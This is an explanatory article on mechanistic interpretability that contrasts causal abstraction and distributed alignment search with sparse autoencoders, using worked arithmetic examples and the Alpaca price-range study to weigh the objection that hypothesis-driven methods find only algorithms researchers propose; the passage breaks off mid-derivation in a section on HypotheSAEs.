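# Hypothesis-driven and discovery-driven interpretability: the dispute over causal abstraction and sparse autoencoders

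## How interventions and sparse autoencoders are used to read a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. Anyone with the network's files can inspect every number in them, but Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that a description in weights and vectors does not convey the principles behind the behaviour. Researchers therefore look for shorter descriptions, and they disagree about how to find them. In causal abstraction, researchers propose a small algorithm and test by experiment whether the network carries it out. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that breaks the first network's internal states into a long list of components, which people or other models then interpret. Critics of causal abstraction object that it can confirm only algorithms somebody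 has already thought of.

Much of the literature comes from researchers involved in this dispute. Atticus Geiger and Christopher Potts helped develop the causal abstraction methods, and researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, helped develop sparse autoencoders.

### Hidden states and the residual stream

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The standard design, the transformer, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called a hidden state.

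*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) describes these vectors as a running total, called the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its output to the stream. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. What one layer adds stays there for later layers to use unless some layer removes it.

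Different layers can use different subspaces of the stream. A subspace is everything one can reach by combining a few chosen directions, such as a flat plane through the origin in three-dimensional space. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream has no privileged axes, because one could rotate it, rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no strong reason to expect the 500th number in a hidden state to represent anything by itself. Both toolkits instead look for features, which are directions or subspaces that represent something.

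### Swapping a hidden state

Suppose a network receives the text `2 * (3 + 5) =` and outputs `16`. A researcher suspects that it first adds 3 and 5, stores the sum in a hidden state, and then multiplies by 2. The correct answer is weak evidence for this, because a network that computed 2 * 3 and 2 * 5 separately and added the results would give the same answer on this and every other input of the same form.

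To test the suspicion, the researcher writes it down as a causal model. Geiger and colleagues define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a set of mechanisms, which are functions that fix the value of each variable given the others. The researcher's model, called the high-level model, has input variables A, B and C, here with the values 2, 3 and 5. An intermediate variable S has the mechanism S = B + C, and the output P has the mechanism P = A * S. The network is also a causal model, though a very large one, whose variables are its individual activations and whose mechanisms come from its weights. The two can be compared because they share this form.

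Intervening on a causal model means overriding a mechanism. If the researcher fixes S at 3 regardless of B and C, P becomes 2 * 3 = 6.

The researcher must also say which part of the network stores S. This pairing of a high-level variable with part of the network's internal state is a mapping, which most papers call an alignment. Suppose the candidate is h, a hidden state somewhere after the closing bracket. The researcher tests it with an interchange intervention, which needs two inputs. The network first processes the source, 3 * (2 + 1) =, and the researcher records h. The network then processes the base, 2 * (3 + 5) =, and partway through, the researcher replaces h with the recorded value and lets the run continue.

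If h stores the inner sum, the later layers now receive 3 instead of 8. The multiplier 2 still comes from the base, so the output should be 6. Neither input has 6 as its own answer, so the network is unlikely to output 6 by accident. The output should instead be 16 if the later layers don't use h, 9 if h stores the final product, and 24 if h stores the outer multiplier (3 * 8). The 6 is the counterfactual label, which is the output the network should give after the intervention according to the high-level model.

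One success proves little, so researchers repeat the swap over many pairs of inputs. The share of swaps after which the network's output equals the counterfactual label is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). An invented batch of five might look like this:

| Base | Source | Counterfactual label | Output after the swap | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 * (3 + 5) | 3 * (2 + 1) | 2 * 3 = 6 | 6 | yes |
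| 3 * (2 + 1) | 2 * (3 + 5) | 3 * 8 = 24 | 24 | yes |
| 4 * (1 + 1) | 5 * (2 + 4) | 4 * 6 = 24 | 24 | yes |
| 5 * (2 + 4) | 4 * (1 + 1) | 5 * 2 = 10 | 30 | no |
| 2 * (6 + 1) | 7 * (2 + 2) | 2 * 4 = 8 | 8 | yes |

Four of the five match, so the IIA is 0.8. In the failed case, changing h had no effect on the output, which is 30, the network's ordinary answer to the base. Perhaps the network stores a second copy of the sum for some inputs, or computes the answer without using h.

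The choice of base and source inputs affects IIA. With the base 2 * (3 + 5) and the source 3 * (4 + 4), both inner sums are 8, so the counterfactual label is 16, the same as the base's own answer, and a swap with no effect would count as a success. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA equals ordinary task accuracy.

### When a high-level model counts as a causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues turn the swap test into a definition. Call the network L and the high-level model H. An intervention I changes L into L_I, and Solve(L_I) stands for the values that all the variables take once the changed network has run. Two translations connect the levels: τ converts a complete state of the network into a complete state of the high-level model, and ω converts interventions on the network into interventions on the high-level model. The requirement is that, for every intervention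 I that ω can translate,

τ(Solve(L_I)) = Solve(H_ω(I)).

On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it, and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention first, applies it to the high-level model, and runs that model. Both routes must give the same result. In the arithmetic case, the researcher on the left sets h to its value on 3 * (2 + 1), runs the network, and translates the final state. On the right, the researcher translates that intervention into "set S to 3" and runs the high-level model. Both should end with A = 2, S = 3 and P = 6.

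For H to be a constructive abstraction, the paper's term for the kind of causal abstraction used to read networks, τ and ω must also come from a mapping. The mapping assigns each high-level variable its own group of network variables, with no overlap between groups, and ignores the remaining network variables. For each high-level variable, it also supplies a function that computes the variable's value from its group's activations.

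Researchers do not have to write all these functions by hand. Once they have chosen the groups and specified how inputs correspond, they can find the rest by running both models on the same inputs. For example, S is 8 on the input 2 * (3 + 5), so whatever value h takes on that input is translated as S = 8. If h took the same value on an input whose inner sum was 7, that value would have to mean both S = 8 and S = 7, and the abstraction would fail. This method translates only hidden states that some real input produces. An arbitrary vector placed in h has no high-level counterpart, which is why the tests use values taken from source inputs.

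A single mismatch violates the equation, so the fourth row of the batch rules out exact abstraction. Networks with complicated tasks will seldom pass, so Geiger and colleagues add a graded version that measures how faithful an explanation is, meaning how close it is to what the network computes. The grade depends on a measure of similarity between the two end states, a probability distribution over the interventions to try, and a statistic that condenses the results into one number. IIA is one such grade, which scores 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise, and takes the average. Geiger and colleagues leave the right choices to the application, since safety may require a perfectly faithful explanation for some inputs but not others.

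### Distributed alignment search

The swap so far replaced all of h, which is a fair test only if h contains the inner sum and nothing else the later layers need. If h also contains the outer multiplier, the swap carries over both values and the output is 3 * 3 = 9. The researcher may then wrongly conclude that h stores the finished product.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to deal with such mixtures. Earlier work had tried out groups of neurons one after another and had assumed that each variable occupies its own group. DAS swaps a subspace and learns which subspace to swap. If b is the hidden state on the base and s the hidden state on the source, the edited state is

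b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb).

For a hidden state of n numbers, R is a matrix with n columns and d rows, where d is the dimension of the subspace. The rows are unit vectors at right angles to each other. Multiplying a hidden state by R gives its coordinate along each row. Rs − Rb is therefore the change needed to make b match s within the subspace, and Rᵀ converts that change back into the network's coordinates. The part of b at right angles to the subspace does not change.

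In a two-dimensional example, h consists of two numbers. The network writes the inner sum along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the multiplier along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). The later layers recover both values and multiply them.

- On the base, the sum is 8 and the multiplier 2, so b = 8(0.6, 0.8) + 2(0.8, −0.6) = (6.4, 5.2).
- On the source, both are 3, so s = 3(0.6, 0.8) + 3(0.8, −0.6) = (4.2, 0.6).
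- Take R = [0.6 0.8]. Then Rb = 3.84 + 4.16 = 8 and Rs = 2.52 + 0.48 = 3, a difference of −5.
- Rᵀ turns −5 into (−3, −4), and the edited state is (6.4, 5.2) + (−3, −4) = (3.4, 1.2).

The edited state equals 3(0.6, 0.8) + 2(0.8, −0.6), which encodes a sum of 3 and a multiplier of 2 and gives an output of 6. Swapping single neurons cannot produce this state. Copying only the first number from the source gives (4.2, 5.2), which the later layers would decode as a sum of 6.68 and a multiplier of 0.24, for an output of about 1.6. Copying only the second gives an output of about 20.6.

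Nobody knows the right R in advance, so DAS finds it by training. The researcher uses the high-level model to prepare a set of examples, each with a base, a source, the variable to target and a counterfactual label. The procedure starts from an arbitrary R, edits the hidden state, lets the network finish its run, and measures how far the output is from the label. Gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting numbers to reduce an error, then alters R. The network's weights and the high-level model stay frozen, so training can only search for a place where the intervention has the predicted effect, and cannot teach the network the arithmetic. The researcher still decides which hidden state to examine and how many dimensions to allow.

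In their 2023 experiments, Geiger and colleagues trained a small three-layer network to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike in that both pairs match or neither does. They compared several high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly. For the model that first computes whether each pair matches, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 0.60. For a rival model whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object, DAS never exceeded 0.55, barely above chance. IIA can therefore distinguish between algorithms that produce the same behaviour. The score also depended on the layer, as the successful model reached only about 0.5 in the third.

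### Sparse autoencoders

SAEs build on the observation that a large body of text may involve a vast number of concepts, while any one passage involves very few (Peng, Movva and colleagues, *Position*, 2025). Many researchers also think that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping, nearly perpendicular directions (the superposition hypothesis). An SAE is meant to recover those directions by describing each hidden state as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary.

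He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. For a hidden state x,

- the encoder computes f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),
- the decoder computes x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec,
- and the loss is ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁.

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vector f(x) has far more entries than x, and each entry is the activation of one feature. The columns of W_dec form the dictionary, and each column is a direction in the hidden state. The decoder rebuilds x by adding up these directions, each multiplied by its activation in f(x).

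The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the activations, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, explains why both terms are needed. Without the reconstruction term, the encoder could produce sparse codes that have lost the content of the hidden state, and without the sparsity term, it could spread every state over many small activations.

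Suppose x = (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild x exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third alone. The activations total 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty is lower when the SAE uses the single feature.

An SAE could lower the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder columns to compensate. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, prevented this by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder column. Other designs enforce sparsity more directly. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The JumpReLU version that He and colleagues use gives every feature its own learned threshold and penalises the number of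 active features, however strongly they activate.

Training a sparse autoencoder requires a large collection of hidden states and no labels. The language model stays frozen, as in DAS, and gradient descent adjusts only the encoder and decoder. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the hidden states. In the largest dictionary, roughly 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

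### How features get their labels

Training a sparse autoencoder produces a dictionary of numbered directions, called features. Feature 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, but training does not produce that description. Because there are millions of features, researchers use a language model to name them.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an early protocol for labelling features. The researchers cut 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text, recorded a feature's activation on every token, and rescaled the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They showed GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations and asked it to suggest a label describing when the feature fires. To test the label, they had GPT-3.5 use it to predict the activation on each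 token of other fragments. A label scores well if the predictions track the real values.

More recent tests often use an easier task. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one language model writes a description of a feature from up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quartile of activation strength. A different model then receives only the description and a piece of text, and predicts whether the feature fires. Some negative examples are deliberately hard because the feature is inactive but another with a similar direction is active. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade the fit between description and text on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the text).

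All of these labels are based on text that activates a feature. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, object that such a label describes what the examples have in common, which may differ from what the feature represents inside the model. Their method inserts the feature's direction into a language model's hidden states and trains the later layers to describe it, without using example texts. On 1,000 strictly filtered features, the largest version agreed with the existing labels 56% of the time. The existing labels came from example texts, so this figure shows how often the two methods agree but not which is right.

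### What the researcher must supply

The difference central to the dispute is visible in the two loss functions. The DAS loss contains counterfactual labels, which researchers cannot calculate without a high-level model. To get 6 for the first pair of sums, the researcher must already have thought of the variable S. The SAE loss contains a hidden state, its reconstruction and a penalty on activity. It includes no task, variable or network output.

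For Peng and colleagues, the main attraction of SAEs is that researchers don't need to know beforehand which concepts will be useful. Geiger and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between supervised and unsupervised methods, and note that with unsupervised ones, somebody still has to work out which features, if any, correspond to a variable in an algorithm. On the arithmetic network, DAS would return a subspace for S and no information about variables the researcher had left out, while an SAE would return thousands of directions, none of them labeled as S.

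## The objection that causal abstraction finds only what researchers propose

The objection to causal abstraction starts from those counterfactual labels. It has four steps:

1. An interchange intervention tests a high-level model, so the high-level model must exist before the test.
2. In practice, a person writes it.
3. People cannot list every candidate, and for some networks they do not know enough to suggest even one.
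4. If a network runs an algorithm that nobody has proposed, causal abstraction will therefore not find it.

Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar make this objection most directly in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026). They write that testing candidates one after another takes a lot of resources and is "not possible when we study systems that we do not fully understand", such as a network trained to solve protein folding. Researchers can propose an algorithm for two-digit addition because they know how to add. Saulus and colleagues have a stake in the argument because their own method learns a high-level model from the network's activations. But the developers of causal abstraction describe their procedure in much the same way. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Potts and two colleagues start with a hypothesised causal model and look for the hidden states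 that match its variables.

The complaint predates 2026. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) calls the usual definitions of abstraction "declarative" because they only settle whether a given high-level model fits a given network under a given translation. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, observes that methods like DAS score a hypothesis but don't indicate which hypothesis to test or what was wrong with one that failed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem for probes, classifiers that predict a concept from hidden states. Researchers must first label data for the concept, so a probe can find only concepts they were already looking for. Geiger and several Anthropic researchers contributed to that review, so both camps accept some version of the point.

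### The parts of a hypothesis

In this argument, "hypothesis" refers to several things, and researchers no longer have to supply all of them. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) studied Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that follows simple instructions. Alpaca is long obsolete, but the study is a good example because it compares several named algorithms on one task, which makes it easy to see which of these things the researchers supplied.

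The prompt told Alpaca to say yes if an item costs between two given prices and no otherwise. If the prices are $1.30 and $8.55, the right answer is yes for an item at $3.50 and no for one at $9.50. The table lists what a researcher must decide before running an interchange intervention on this task.

| Part | In the price task | With DAS | With Boundless DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Judge whether an amount lies between two prices | Researcher chooses | Researcher chooses |
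| Input pairs | Two prompts with different amounts or prices | Researcher chooses | Researcher chooses |
| Variable | Whether the amount is above the lower price | Researcher chooses | Researcher chooses |
| Full algorithm | The rule that leads from this variable to yes or no | Researcher chooses | Researcher chooses |
| Location | A layer and a token | Researcher tries several | Researcher tries several |
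| Subspace size | The number of dimensions to swap | Researcher tries several | Training finds it |
| Subspace directions | Which directions to swap | Training finds them | Training finds them |

The variable and the algorithm have separate rows because a variable alone does not produce a counterfactual label. A researcher who suspects that Alpaca stores "above the lower price" must also say what Alpaca should output when that value changes. The researcher doesn't have to specify the rest of the algorithm, such as how Alpaca processes the digits or in what order it makes its comparisons.

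Boundless DAS is the method that Wu and colleagues introduced in this study. With ordinary DAS and a hidden state of 1,024 numbers, a researcher should in principle repeat the training for every subspace size from 1 to 1,024. In practice researchers try a few sizes and may miss the right one. Boundless DAS adjusts the size and the directions in the same training run. It rotates the whole hidden state into new coordinates and gives each variable a block of neighbouring coordinates. The two ends of the block, b₁ and b₂, are numbers that training can change. Coordinate k gets the weight

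m_k = σ((k − b₁)/β) · σ((b₂ − k)/β),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The edited coordinate is (1 − m_k) times its value on the base plus m_k times its value on the source.

Suppose the block runs from b₁ = 0 to b₂ = 3.5. When β is 1, coordinate 3 has a weight of 0.59 and coordinate 4 a weight of 0.37, so the edit blends base and source. A small shift in b₂ then changes the network's output slightly, which gradient descent can use to improve b₂. Wu and colleagues lower β during training. At β = 0.1 the two weights are 0.99 and 0.01, so the edit swaps the first three coordinates almost completely and barely changes the rest. In the successful runs on Alpaca, each variable occupied 5–10% of the space, or roughly 200 to 400 of the 4,096 dimensions.

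Neither method learns the location. Wu and colleagues ran the training at seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, for each token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt, and compared the scores. They only needed to include the right location in this grid. Later methods such as HyperDAS also learn where to intervene. The objection therefore has little force against the last three rows of the table and concerns the first four, especially the variable and the algorithm.

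### Four candidate algorithms for one task

Wu and colleagues wrote down four high-level models, each of which solves the price task perfectly.

| High-level model | Intermediate variable | Best IIA | IIA with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and Right Boundary | The same, plus whether the amount is below the upper price | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
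| Mid-point Distance | The price halfway between the two | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket Identity | The pair of prices, stored as one value | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

In Mid-point Distance, the answer is yes if the amount's distance from the midpoint of the two prices is at most half the gap between them. The four models differ in their counterfactual labels.

Suppose the base question is whether 2.00 lies between 3.00 and 8.00, and the source question is whether 6.00 lies between 4.00 and 9.00. Under Left Boundary, the swap changes "above the lower price" from false to true. Since 2.00 is also below 8.00, the counterfactual label is yes. Under Bracket Identity, the swap brings in the prices 4.00 and 9.00, and the label is no because 2.00 is not between them. Under Mid-point Distance, the label is also no, because the halfway price becomes 6.50, which is 4.50 from 2.00, and half the gap between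 the prices is 2.50.

Other pairs are less informative. If the source question is whether 4.00 lies between 1.00 and 5.00, all the models predict yes. A wrong model can succeed on many pairs like this, particularly when the only possible answers are yes and no. The scores therefore mean little without the baseline in the last column, which Wu and colleagues obtained by swapping random directions. The two boundary models beat their baseline by at least 0.36, and the other two by at most 0.12. Alpaca answered 85% of the prompts correctly, which roughly limits how high IIA can go, although a swap occasionally corrects a wrong answer.

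The researchers also mapped the scores by layer and token. High scores for the boundary models clustered in a few places, most clearly around layer 10, one or two tokens after the amount. The information appeared again later at the final token. The other two models had weaker scores, spread over the whole map.

These results cast doubt on whether Alpaca works from a halfway price or a stored pair of prices, but they give no hint that it compares the amount with each price separately. In this respect, Mueller and colleagues are right about failed hypotheses. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) extracts more information from a failed hypothesis by grouping inputs according to whether the proposed model predicts the network's behaviour on them. On a toy logic task, these groups helped improve the high-level model step by step. The paper acknowledges that the method still needs a task and a first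 candidate model.

### If the right algorithm had been missing

Suppose Wu and colleagues had thought of only the two losing models. Their best score would have been 0.72, well below Alpaca's accuracy of 0.85. They would have known that something was wrong, but not whether Alpaca was running some other algorithm or running one of theirs and storing the variable in a form that a search over linear subspaces misses. They name both possibilities when they warn that a failed search does not prove the absence of structure, and they say that they can test only the causal models they think of. The fourth step of the objection holds here because they would not have found the boundary checks, although the low scores would have prompted more work.

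A list with only Left Boundary would have been more misleading. That model scored highest of the four, so the researchers might well have stopped there, with a description that was true but left out half of what they went on to find. In Left Boundary, the comparison with the upper price happens inside the final step, and the test doesn't examine how the network carries out that step. Wu and colleagues added the two-variable model because they could see that Left Boundary covered only one of the prices. The two-variable model's slightly lower score is weak evidence against it, because locating two variables at once is harder than locating one.

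Geiger and colleagues met a similar case in their 2023 paper on DAS. They trained BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, as when "taxi" becomes "car". Their high-level model had a variable for whether the first word implies the second, and DAS found a subspace for it with a perfect IIA of 1.00. They then searched that subspace for the identity of a word and found it with an IIA of 0.97 or 0.98. They concluded that BERT had stored the two words side by side, not the relation between them. The same check on their network for comparing pairs of objects scored about 0.5, which is chance, so the check can fail. If they had not thought to run the check, they would have had no reason to doubt their first description, because its score was perfect.

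Philosophers of science call this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, explains that it affects eliminative inference, which means accepting an explanation because its competitors have failed. If nobody considered the true explanation, elimination can lead to a false one. The Alpaca result has support beyond elimination, because the boundary models also made correct predictions in new conditions. Wu and colleagues learned a mapping for Left Boundary with the prices fixed at 5.49 and 8.49, and it scored 0.95 when they changed the prices to 2.51 and 5.51. An algorithm that nobody has thought of is therefore more likely to add detail to their finding than to overturn it.

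### Algorithms that nobody would propose

The price task is an easy one for researchers to propose hypotheses about, because most people can do it in their heads and can imagine a few ways to go about it. The third step of the objection concerns harder cases, and it combines a claim about numbers with a claim about knowledge.

Researchers cannot test every possible algorithm. Infinitely many algorithms can produce any given input-output behaviour, and each candidate needs its own round of training at every layer and token position tested. Wu and colleagues also repeated each run with three random seeds. But scientists in other fields also test short lists of hypotheses, so this limit is a minor problem unless the lists tend to omit the right answer.

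There is some evidence that neural networks use methods researchers would not think to propose. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which totals wrap around like the hours on a clock. People would add the numbers and subtract 12 if the total is too large. The network instead used a method based on the Fourier transform, which amounts to treating numbers as angles and combining rotations. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is 270 degrees and 7 is 210 degrees. Their sum is 480 degrees, the same position as 120 degrees, or 4 o'clock. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect.

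Mueller and colleagues give the example of a network trained on the board game Othello. One group of researchers assumed that it represented pieces as black or white. A second group found that it represented them as "my pieces" and "the opponent's pieces", so the representation switches every turn. The first group's guess was close but used the wrong variable.

Both examples also count against the strongest reading of the objection. People found the Fourier method and the switching board, and could then write them down and test them as hypotheses. Sharkey and colleagues mention follow-up work on the Othello network as an example of researchers proposing, testing and revising explanations by hand. A wrong first list of hypotheses delays discovery, possibly for a long time, but does not rule it out.

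Protein folding is harder, because people cannot predict a protein's structure from its sequence unaided and so have no method of their own to propose. The claim that they can propose nothing still goes too far, since a biochemist could suggest a single variable, such as whether two parts of the chain touch, and ask whether the network represents it. Not knowing how to do a task therefore rules out full algorithms sooner than it rules out single variables. But testing a single variable requires predicting how the output will change, which may be hard when nobody knows how the variable contributes to the result.

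The second step says that a person writes the high-level model, which is usual but not required. Mueller and colleagues suggested in 2024 that language models could generate hypotheses for DAS to check. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), an agent receives observations about one component of a network and proposes what the component computes, which tokens it works on and what it contributes to later steps. If tests refute the proposal, the agent must explain the failure before it makes another. The hypotheses from such a system are not limited to what people can think of, but the tests still cover only what the system proposes.

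### Discovery and justification

Defenders of causal abstraction can reply that the origin of a hypothesis has no bearing on whether it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* traces this position to the nineteenth century, when philosophers began to separate the generation of new knowledge from its validation. Richardson's *Freedom in a Scientific Society* recounts that Hans Reichenbach gave these their standard names, the context of discovery and the context of justification, in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). Karl Popper likewise held that how an idea occurs to someone may interest psychologists but is irrelevant to the logical analysis of scientific knowledge.

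On this view, it doesn't matter that Wu and colleagues came up with Left Boundary by thinking about prices. Left Boundary predicted the results of thousands of possible swaps, and Alpaca's outputs could have contradicted those predictions but mostly did not. If critics mean that a result is invalid because a person guessed it in advance, the distinction answers their objection. A successful swap can mislead for other reasons, but those would apply equally to a hypothesis that came from an SAE.

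The distinction does not answer the complaint about limited reach, because it concerns how to assess hypotheses and deliberately sets aside where they come from. An accurate blood test for malaria won't detect a different disease that no doctor thought to test for. Similarly, justification is enough to find out whether Alpaca checks the lower price, but finding out what Alpaca does with prices also requires a way to come up with the right hypotheses.

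According to *On Reichenbach's Distinction Between "Context of Discovery" and "Context of Justification"*, philosophers criticised Reichenbach's view as one-sided because it underrated what discovery and justification have in common as parts of scientific knowledge. Interpretability researchers have a practical reason to agree, because they usually want to learn what a network does and so must find hypotheses as well as test them.

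### The need for matched inputs

The defence also assumes that the proposer's expectations do not influence the test. In an interchange intervention they can, because the researcher who proposes the high-level model also chooses the base and source inputs.

Potts, one of the developers of DAS, concedes that this is a real concern. To look for the inner sum in 2 * (3 + 5), a researcher will want a closely matched source such as 3 * (2 + 1). Both expressions have one multiplier and one bracket, so their parts clearly correspond. The correspondence is much less clear for (1 + 2) * (3 + 5), which has two inner sums and whose tokens don't line up with those of the original. The network must also compute this expression's multiplier, which the high-level model treats as an input. The easiest solution is to leave such expressions out, and Potts accepts that choices like this may bias the test in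 favour of the hypothesis.

A network might add the numbers in the bracket only when the expression has the form A * (B + C), and use a different procedure for all other expressions. If every base and source has that form, the IIA could be 1.00. The researcher would then have a correct account of how the network handles that form, but could easily mistake it for an account of how the network does arithmetic. SAEs do not require matched pairs, so they avoid this problem.

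Wu and colleagues made similar choices. They used a single template and kept the gap between the two prices between $2.50 and $7.50, because Alpaca made mistakes outside that range. This was reasonable, since testing how a model does a task requires a model that can do it. But the restriction also selects the cases where a tidy algorithm is most likely to appear.

They then relaxed some of these conditions by putting 20 unrelated passages in front of the prompt in one test and asking for "True" or "False" instead of yes and no in another. The best IIA for Left and Right Boundary was 0.83 in both tests, slightly below the original 0.86. They also tested 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly. The best score fell to 0.71, but the scores across layers and tokens still had a correlation of 0.84 with the original ones. Alpaca therefore seems to use the boundary checks even when it answers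 wrongly. These results make it unlikely that the finding depends on a lucky choice of prompts.

However, all of the checks stay within the price task, which people chose. Sharkey and colleagues point out that an explanation can fit a network's average behaviour on a human-defined task but fit individual inputs badly, which suggests that the network may divide up its work differently. They also warn of "streetlight interpretability", because researchers have tended to choose tasks that are simple to define and study. The price task is one of these, and its output is a single yes or no, so the tests could not detect anything else Alpaca computes about the prices unless it changes that answer.

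## What sparse autoencoders can discover without a hypothesis

An SAE needs no price task or list of candidate algorithms, so it might find a variable no researcher had thought to test. In early 2025, however, several large comparisons found that SAEs did worse than much simpler methods. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept those results but argue that they come from tasks where the concept is an input, which SAEs handle poorly, and that SAEs do well when the concept is the output.

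A concept here is anything people can describe in words that a text may or may not contain, such as "mentions dogs". Someone who wants to detect texts about dogs, or to make a model talk about dogs, already knows the concept. Many tools work in this case, because one can collect texts with and without dogs and train a classifier on them. Someone who wants to know why readers click on certain headlines doesn't yet know which concepts to collect examples of. They need a list of candidates, and Peng and colleagues recommend using SAEs to find them.

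### Known and unknown concepts

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran one of the comparisons that Peng and colleagues discuss. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They trained some classifiers on the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and others on the activations of an SAE trained on those hidden states. The SAE gave no consistent advantage, even when examples were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled, where they had expected it to help.

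Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising. An SAE computes its features from the hidden state and rebuilds that state imperfectly, so the features cannot hold more information about basketball than the hidden state, and they usually hold less. Steering pushes a model's output towards a concept, but the plain instruction "mention dogs" also does this well, because developers train language models to follow instructions.

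Their main example of success inside a language model comes from Anthropic. Researchers there looked at the features active while a model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active, and the line ended in "rabbit". Interventions confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme. When the model added 36 and 59, the researchers found a feature for adding roughly 40 to roughly 50 and another for a final digit of 5, which together give 95. Few people would have proposed this method as a high-level model, since the one taught in school adds the units and carries the one. The researchers used transcoders, a variant of the SAE that predicts a later layer's output from an earlier layer's state, and Peng and colleagues count these as SAEs.

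Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a more modest discovery in March 2025. While training classifiers to recognise prompts that ask for harmful help, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found through SAE features that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, for instance in whether they ended with a bracket. A classifier could have scored well just by checking for brackets. The team had not been looking for this difference, so it is a fair example of SAEs finding an unknown concept.

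But Smith and colleagues think they could have found the problem without SAEs, given more time. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried SAEs on spurious correlations and poor-quality data, which are discovery tasks by Peng and colleagues' definition, and got similar results from simple methods. The distinction between known and unknown concepts therefore helps explain why SAEs lose on known ones, but it is weaker support for the claim that they win on unknown ones. Establishing that claim requires a comparison in which every method has to find the concepts itself.

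### Finding out what makes people click

Movva, Peng and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025), ran such a contest. Movva and Peng are also the lead authors of the paper that draws the distinction, so they were testing their own method and supporting their own argument. The method, HypotheSAEs, starts from a collection of texts and an outcome for each, such as headlines and their click rates. It has three steps:

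1. An embedding model turns each text into a vector of 1,536 numbers, and a small SAE with roughly a thousand features learns to rebuild those vectors. The outcome plays no part in this step.
2. A regression with a penalty on the size of its coefficients predicts the outcome from the features. The researchers adjust the penalty until exactly as many features remain as they want hypotheses.
3. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, reads ten texts that activate a feature strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and describes the difference. It does this three times, and the method keeps the description that best separates new examples.

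The descriptions are the hypotheses, for example that headlines mentioning surprise or shock get more clicks. Movva and colleagues prove a condition under which a useful feature yields a useful description. Let Y be an outcome between 0 and 1, let Z equal 1 when the feature fires, and let Z′ equal 1 when the description fits the text. The separation S(Z) is the gap in average outcome between texts that activate the feature and texts that do not:

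S(Z) = |E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]|.

They define S(Z′) in the same way for the description, and show that

|S(Z′) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(Pr[Z′ = 0], Pr[Z = 0]).

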